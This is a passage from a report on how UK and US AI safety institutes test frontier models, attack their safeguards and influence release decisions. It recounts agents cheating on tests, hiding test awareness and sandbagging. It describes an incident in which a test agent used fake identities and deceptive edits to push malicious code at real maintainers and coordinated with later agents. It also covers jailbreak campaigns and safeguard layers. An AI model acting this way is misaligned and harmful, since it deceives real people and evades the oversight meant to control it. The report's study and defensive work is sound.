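A test also stops being useful once every leading model passes it, because it can't show which model is more dangerous or how much harder a task each could manage. Mythos Preview solved 100% of Cybench on the first attempt, according to Failure First's analysis of Anthropic's system card. AISI expects the same to happen with simulated networks that have no defences. Tests that are too hard don't reveal differences between models either. In the November 2024 report, every model failed three of AISI's hacking tasks.

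Agents sometimes cheat, for instance by using a mistake in the test to find the flag instead of carrying out the intended attack. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers learn little from such a success about the skill they meant to measure, although finding a hole in a test can itself be a hacking skill. They have to read what the agent did, or at least use software to pick out the suspicious parts. AISI has published a tool for this called Transect.

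Perhaps the hardest problem is that a model may recognise the test. It might then behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Failure First reports that Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested, without mentioning it, about 29% of the time. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running it, despite AISI's precautions. AISI therefore advises caution about its own sabotage results, because a model that declined to sabotage research may have done so only because it guessed it was being watched.

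A model can deliberately fail at an attack it is able to carry out. A failed attempt is therefore weaker evidence of what the model can do than a successful one, which shows that it has the ability.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools.

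On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 had been trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

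The agent had looked up the people who maintained the project and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A maintainer rejected the proposed code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm but said several attempts had come close to succeeding.

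Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the recorded actions were part of this single sustained effort.

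AISI's own mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed that models with alignment training (training to act as people intend) wouldn't need the instruction.

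### Did Mythos 5 think it was a game?

The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. In August AISI couldn't say whether it had. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations that make this explanation much less convincing.

In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were unsound. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

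The people in these replays really were simulated, so a model that concluded this was right, even if it gave bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, since the model had produced the same kind of reasoning in July, when the people were real. A company using an agent could hardly rely on it to tell real people from simulated ones, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) points out that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision.

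Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5's actions "impacted real people and organizations". Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company called the behaviour severe. Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that their conclusions differ on why newer models did better. The newer models may have learned to behave better, or only to recognise this kind of scenario. A replay can't easily show which explanation is right, because it is itself a test.

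Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from labs other than Anthropic. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

### Running dangerous tests safely

AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, and staff now have to justify each exception. It is also building controls that limit what an agent can do online. For example, an agent might be able to download approved tools but not create accounts or post messages. These restrictions make the tests somewhat less realistic, because real attackers have the whole internet. Testers could supply copies of useful websites inside the simulation, but a model may more easily recognise the copies as part of a test.

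AISI is also introducing monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can block an action. The July behaviour began on 25 July, three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring not designed to watch the agents. An alarm alone would still be too slow for some actions, since an agent can post malicious code in seconds, so blocking dangerous actions in advance is safer.

Testers also need to confirm that an environment is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access, so a model could have believed its instructions and still attacked a real company. Before each test, someone should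 try to connect to outside systems from inside the environment, and cancel the test if they succeed.

Old transcripts may contain similar incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set that included a break-in from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no other cases as serious. AISI had scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

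AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Telling agents explicitly which systems and people are off limits would also help, but the containment has to work even if an agent ignores those instructions, because part of the test is often to find out whether it will.

AISI published its account of the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. It had already told GitHub and contacted other affected parties, and it planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic responded by calling for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

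## Testing safeguards and getting weaknesses repaired

In a safeguard test, testers try to get harmful help from the product as the lab plans to ship it, with safeguards such as the filters around the model and the system that bans suspicious accounts left on. In a capability test, they want those safeguards off. Labs can act on safeguard results more easily than on capability results. A lab can often repair a weakness in a filter quickly and ask the testers to try again, but it can do little about a high hacking score except retrain the model or restrict who uses it.

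GPT-5.5 went through both kinds of test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI measured the model's hacking ability using a copy that refused less often. AISI separately attacked the safeguards against hacking misuse, using malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Such an attack succeeds only if the model's answer breaks the lab's own policy, so a dangerous answer that the policy allows doesn't count as a jailbreak.

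An attacker usually has to get past several layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the model's own refusals, a fast filter that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower AI model that checks those conversations and blocks dangerous answers. The two larger GPT-5.6 models also have a filter that monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of biological cases but only 80.6% of hacking cases.

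Several imperfect layers can still give good protection if they fail on different requests. Suppose a model refuses 90% of attacks and a filter catches 90% of them. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the filter misses exactly the attacks that the model misses, 10% do. OpenAI trains its model to refuse harmful biology requests separately from its filters, to make the two less likely to fail on the same requests. A universal jailbreak that works on the whole product gets past all the layers.

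### From finding to release

When testers found a jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI judged how serious it was by measuring first how much prohibited help it unlocked, and then whether the model still worked properly under it. The second measurement matters because some jailbreaks impair the model so badly that its answers are of little use.

OpenAI tested a jailbreak on GPT-5.6 before and after strengthening its safeguards. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking test called CyberGym, compared with 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. This is an unusually clear measurement of a repair, although OpenAI made it itself and it covers only one attack.

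Labs can rate the severity of jailbreaks differently, so claims such as "no high-severity jailbreaks" are hard to compare between labs. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with other companies on a common rating system. An institute that tests several labs' models would be well placed to help write one, and would have less reason than the labs to define "severe" too narrowly.

The testers then report the weakness privately, because anyone could use a published jailbreak until the lab blocked it. Security researchers have long reported software flaws this way. In September 2025 UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the same approach would work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is that blocking one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, whereas a software patch usually removes the flaw.

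A lab can make a narrow repair that stops only the reported attack or a broad one that also stops similar attacks. Broad repairs protect better but interfere more with legitimate work. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and it lets users whose harmless requests are blocked retry them on a less capable model. SecureBio found a similar trade-off in biology. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

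After a repair, testers should repeat the original attack, try variations on it, and look for new attacks. OpenAI did all three with Astra. None of the old jailbreaks or their variations succeeded on its benchmark, but OpenAI found more jailbreaks when it searched for new attacks, and then worked to block them. An outside retest is also useful, because the people who designed a repair may not think of the ways around it.

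Finally, the lab has to decide whether to delay the release. The decision should depend on how much skill and time an attacker would need, and how much harm they could then do. The lab can't sensibly wait until nobody can find a jailbreak, because OpenAI considers it likely that some will exist for any model of this kind. A jailbreak that gives an unskilled user serious help with a weapon seems a good reason to delay. If a jailbreak took an expert several days and set off alarms throughout, the lab might reasonably release the model and fix the weakness in an update. Open-weight models need a stricter rule because a lab can't repair them after release.

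### What testers and labs need from each other

Testers need to know exactly what the lab prohibits, or they may spend days extracting answers that the lab considers acceptable. Anthropic gave the institutes specific prohibited requests and the criteria it uses to judge answers, and AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy when it tested GPT-5.6. Testers also need a version of the model that matches the one the lab will release.

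The lab needs a report that lets its engineers reproduce the attack, ideally with a complete record of it, and it needs the testers to keep the attack secret. It also needs to know how much the testers' special access helped them. Otherwise, it may rush to fix a weakness that no outsider could find while leaving one that is easier to exploit.

Labs and institutes both benefit when the same testers return. According to Anthropic, public bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialists who know the system well can find subtler problems. This favours continuous testing over a single test before each launch. It also makes staff turnover at the institutes more damaging, because testers who leave take their knowledge of several labs' defences with them.

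### The repairs of 2025

The best-documented repairs appear in two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. The most specific case involves ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in it. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they were logged in. Because the victim would have been an OpenAI customer, the company had an obvious commercial reason to act.

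CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections stood in the way, but with further work its testers built a complete attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about the attack, but it didn't say exactly what it changed or whether CAISI tested the fix.

The ChatGPT Agent case is strong evidence that an institute can get a product repaired, and weaker evidence for testing before release. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but CAISI attacked the version customers were already using.

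AISI's work with OpenAI was broader. From May 2025 it tested safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its filters. By testing the complete product, AISI found gaps in its configuration that a test of the model alone would probably have missed. OpenAI gives no repair times for these reports.

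OpenAI said that by the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but they took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. This is a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off its banning system for AISI's tests. A determined attacker might also avoid a ban by spreading the work over many accounts.

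AISI can't take all the credit for the improvement either. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant PhDs submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent alone, that 16 of those attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers used the findings to make repairs before launch. Other testers might well have found some of the weaknesses AISI discovered, though perhaps later.

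Anthropic's account covers tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter what users send to the model and what it answers. By Anthropic's figures, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. CAISI and AISI attacked several versions, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gives five kinds of weakness or attack as examples, but no total or repair times. It explicitly says it patched one kind. Two others led to better detection, and Anthropic was still using the most recent finding to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

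In the remaining example, the testers developed a universal jailbreak, which led to the largest change that either company reported. Anthropic decided that blocking only this jailbreak would leave the underlying kind of weakness in place, so it "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards. It could have gotten good publicity from a much simpler patch, which suggests that it took the finding seriously.

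The institutes support these accounts but add little to them. NIST said CAISI's research had led to "concrete security improvements", and AISI welcomed the two companies' posts. Both referred readers to the companies for details. Neither published its own list of what it had reported and what the labs had fixed, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the findings led to a repair.

### Two tests of hacking safeguards in 2026

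AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI provided, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. It says the final version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns, which is reassuring about those attacks but doesn't cover the one AISI found. With a correctly configured copy and perhaps a few more days, AISI might have been able to check whether the final safeguards blocked that attack too.

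AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, which was released widely in July. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks AISI had reported. This is a weaker claim than OpenAI makes about four private testing organisations, all of whose findings it says it mitigated before launch. AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks with more testing.

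GPT-5.6 is a good example of how little testers can learn about the next weakness from repairing the last one. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. If the repairs had made new jailbreaks scarce, AISI should have needed more time in each round or found none. OpenAI doesn't publish how long each round took, so there may have been some progress that outsiders can't see.

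An independent test gave a more favourable result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. These results don't necessarily contradict AISI's, because AISI again had much deeper access to OpenAI's safeguards than a real attacker would. The two groups may also have used different standards for success, and OpenAI had been repairing the safeguards in the meantime.

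OpenAI reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak for Astra that met the company's severity criteria. OpenAI's own team, which had deeper access, found some that helped with developing attacks. AISI tested Astra before release, but OpenAI names no government institute in its account of the jailbreak testing, so it is unclear whether either institute got any of these safeguards repaired.

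| Safeguards or product | Institute | Findings | Time to repair | What changed | Institute's retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | 2 vulnerabilities | Within one business day | Both fixed; no details | Not reported |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | AISI | More than a dozen reports | Not published | Product, enforcement and filters | Repeated rounds |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2024–25 | CAISI and AISI | Five examples, no total | Not published | Patches, better detection, restructured safeguards | Several versions tested |
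| GPT-5.5 hacking safeguards, 2026 | AISI | 1 universal jailbreak | Not published | Several updates | Couldn't verify the final version |
| GPT-5.6 hacking safeguards, 2026 | AISI | Jailbreaks in every round, no total | Not published | Work to block those reported by launch | New jailbreaks in every round |

### Harder to defeat, but still defeated

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, although the best safeguards had become much harder to defeat. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart by measuring how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

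Both findings can be true because one is about whether an expert eventually succeeds and the other is about how much work it takes. Some safes are similarly rated by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools. A lab has to block harmful requests however they are phrased, in any language, without blocking too many harmless ones, while an attacker needs only one phrasing that works. It would be surprising if experts with good access ever failed completely, at least with current methods.

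The extra hours still hinder attackers, especially when the lab monitors for misuse and bans those it catches. Suppose each hour of probing carried a 30% chance of a ban. An attacker who needed ten minutes would finish without a ban about 94% of the time, but one who needed seven hours would finish only about 8% of the time (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). AISI also expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

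The 40-fold figure, however, compares two unnamed systems, possibly from different companies, in one of the most heavily defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, the time needed for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company. A large part of the 40-fold difference could therefore come from which companies built the two systems, rather than from six months of progress. For some kinds of request outside the areas companies have concentrated on, the team needed only about ten minutes.

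Hacking may be harder to safeguard against than biological misuse because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. An AI lab can refuse most detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous and inconvenience few people, but a company checking its own software needs a model that can find flaws. AISI likewise found that safeguards may be easier to build against misuse that resembles few harmless uses. This might explain why AISI was still defeating OpenAI's hacking safeguards within hours in 2026.

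More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. Using results from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the main factor is how much effort and money the company puts into its defences. This is fairly hopeful for the institutes, because a lab with weak safeguards could improve them without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. But it also means that the labs most willing to work with the institutes may be the ones that need their help least.

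Estimates of how many expert hours a jailbreak takes also go out of date. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do most of the work, a jailbreak that once took an expert seven hours might take one hour and some computing. Institutes should retest old safeguards with new tools and report the cost of the computing along with the expert hours.

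### Faults that nobody has found yet

Repairs are the most direct recorded effect of institute testing. When a tester reports a fault and the lab changes its product, the effect is much easier to trace than an influence on the company's general attitude to safety. The British government makes the larger claim that UK AISI's findings also help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", but the institute's factsheet gives no example of one.

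The record is also selective, because the labs mostly decide which repairs to describe. A lab has more reason to publicise a fault it fixed in one business day than one that took three months or that it chose not to fix. Some unfavourable findings are still published, including ones that embarrass OpenAI in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards. But only one of the five cases in the table has a reported repair time, which is very short.

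Even a complete list of repairs wouldn't show how many weaknesses remain, but testers could estimate this roughly by having two teams search separately and comparing their lists. If one team found 12 weaknesses, the other found 10, and 2 were on both lists, a standard estimate of the total would be 12 × 10 / 2 = 60. The teams would have found 20 different weaknesses and missed about 40. If 9 were on both lists, the estimate would be about 13, which is how many the teams would already have found.

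The method's estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. Testers would also have to agree on when two jailbreaks count as the same weakness, which is harder than it is for ordinary software flaws. AISI and CAISI could still try the method on the next model they both test, as long as they didn't share their findings until both had finished.

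## When a release is limited, delayed or withdrawn

After testing, a lab can release a model to everyone, give it to a few organisations first, or hold it back until the safeguards improve. It can also withdraw a model after release if it has kept the weights private. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces limited release back to 2019, when OpenAI published its early model GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study it.

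Limited release works better against hacking than against most other dangers, because the first users can fix their own systems before attackers get similar capabilities. It helps less with biological risks, because a hospital with early access can't remove its patients' vulnerability to disease the way a company can fix flaws in its software. Delaying the release for everyone makes defenders wait too, and withdrawing a model disrupts every customer who has built it into a product.

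Labs and the US government tried most of these options between April and July 2026.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Limited release | Withdrawal after three days | Limited release, then general release |
| Who decided | Anthropic | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
| Main evidence | Anthropic's tests on real software | A jailbreak found by Amazon researchers | Hacking ability close to that of Anthropic's Mythos models |
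| Legal power | None needed | Export controls | None |
| How long | No general release | Controls from 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |
| Institutes' part | AISI very probably tested it beforehand; CAISI had a briefing | AISI tested the safeguards before release; CAISI tested the repair | AISI tested the safeguards before release |

### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely internally on 24 February 2026. Its testers found that the model could discover zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks that exploited them by itself. According to Anthropic, its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, though in a test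 setup that lacked some of the browser's defences.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It monitored their use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because blocking would have stopped much of the defensive work.

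Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require any of this. The company said so in the model's system card, where it also concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Under the policy alone, Anthropic could apparently have sold the model to everyone. The restriction therefore depended on the judgement of the company's leaders, who could have changed their minds without breaking a written rule.

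AISI had very probably tested the model by then. Anthropic wrote in the system card that government organisations had tested it for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The card also reports, without naming the tester, that an early version completed a simulated attack on a company network, which no other model had done, but failed on a second network modelled on industrial equipment. AISI published the same two results after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed the company network simulation, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished the industrial one, Cooling Tower.

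CAISI's role is less clear. Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer that it had briefed CAISI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, before the launch and had offered to help the government evaluate the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that it was unclear whether the government was accepting the offer. Relations between Anthropic and the government were bad at the time. The Pentagon had tried to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a judge had blocked the designation while the case continued.

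Anthropic says it included the outside results in its overall risk assessment. But it says it restricted the model because of what its own testers found in real software, so AISI's results from simulated networks probably supported a decision that Anthropic would have made anyway.

AISI's work was more useful to everyone else because AISI had no product to promote. Some people dismissed the restriction as a publicity stunt, and a company can make a product sound impressive by calling it too dangerous to sell. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI tested in May, completed The Last Ones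 in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3.

Early results for defenders look good. By 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. The flaws still had to be repaired, though, and the partners had limited time. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

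Mythos also changed the administration's mind about AI oversight. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes it as the first model to cause panic in Washington and reports that, within a month of the announcement, White House officials were briefing the labs on early plans for vetting new models. Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June.

### Fable 5 is released and recalled

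On 9 June, one week after the order and nine weeks after holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Its safeguards passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of Glasswing partners "in collaboration with the US government", as Anthropic put it.

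Fable 5 was at least as capable as the model Anthropic had held back. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in April the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 now because it felt more confident in its guardrails. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them.

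Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* lists the US government, AISI and several private organisations among those who attacked the safeguards before release. They and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

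Then researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a way around them. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also names the Amazon finding as the reported reason for what the government did next.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick ordered the company to immediately suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

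Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also resisted the administration's requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

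### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government gave its reasons only in outline. It feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. RUSI reports that Lutnick's letter cited "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials were particularly worried about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia. On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

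The case for the directive is stronger than these brief statements suggest. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos-class hacking ability too dangerous for the public in April, and acceptable in June only because of the safeguards. Someone got past those safeguards within three days of launch. Officials could not yet know how much else the technique would unlock or who else had found it. Anthropic could restore the models if the fear proved exaggerated, but a successful attack on a power grid could not be undone.

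The choice of legal power fits that argument less well, because a foreign spy can use an American's account and an American criminal can use a jailbreak. The directive addressed the intended danger only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart and therefore shut everyone out.

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix any flaws. The company argued that one narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every lab would essentially stop all new releases. This last argument has some force, because no lab can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak.

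Anthropic published its best evidence later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its testers gave the same material to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, attackers could get from other models whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

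But this comparison shows only that the examples in Amazon's report were harmless, not what the technique would have done on harder targets. Testers could find out by trying the jailbreak on Fable 5 with tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 solved them, the jailbreak would have released the dangerous ability. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor would be much more convincing. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published a test of this kind.

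CAISI could probably have run a test within a few days. The government could have asked for a short suspension while CAISI worked, and promised to publish the reason for its decision. That would have addressed the fear of an unknown jailbreak and much of Anthropic's complaint about process. Anthropic wrote on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

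Some observers suspected a political motive, given the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. RUSI's analysis describes Anthropic as the public example of what Washington can do to a lab. Two weeks later, the administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, which suggests that the motive was not purely retaliation. But it only asked OpenAI, whereas it had ordered Anthropic, so the quarrel may still have affected how harshly officials acted.

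### The models return

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American users, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, so officials seem to have worried more about who would use the model than about which requests it would carry out.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, almost 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government on extending access to them.

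In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless work more often, particularly routine coding and debugging. This is a narrow repair in the sense used in the previous section, and outsiders can infer little from the figure about variations on the technique.

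CAISI tested the safeguards both before and after this change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary, made when it badly needed a favourable verdict. CAISI's own wording may well have been more or less favourable, or included conditions. Anthropic's summary also covers the old safeguards, so if it is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of protections that the government had found inadequate on 12 June. Either nobody had asked the testers by then, or their opinion wasn't decisive.

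In his letter ending the controls, which Reuters saw, Lutnick referred to promises by Anthropic. Sobhan reports that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

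Anthropic published its own, longer version as four commitments:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give "designated government partners" expanded early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate, tell the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send the government its reports on attackers before publishing them, and take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
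- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other labs towards a common, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic says the list combines nearly two years of existing cooperation with new proposals. The computing power and dedicated teams would help an institute with a budget of $10 million a year, but they would also make it more dependent on a company it tests. Anthropic did not promise to wait for the testers' results or to follow their advice. Still, Lutnick's threat to reimpose the controls makes these commitments stronger than most voluntary promises.

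The dispute also produced a proposal for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak shows that the rating depends on how raters combine the four scores. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak would score very low on the first two items. It would probably score high on effort, since asking a model to fix flaws in code takes little skill. If raters added the four scores, the jailbreak might rate as moderate. If they multiplied them, it would rate as minor, which seems more sensible because an easy trick that gives an attacker nothing new is nearly harmless. An official who doubted Anthropic's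 low score for the first item would reach a very different result by either method.

### GPT-5.6 waits thirteen days

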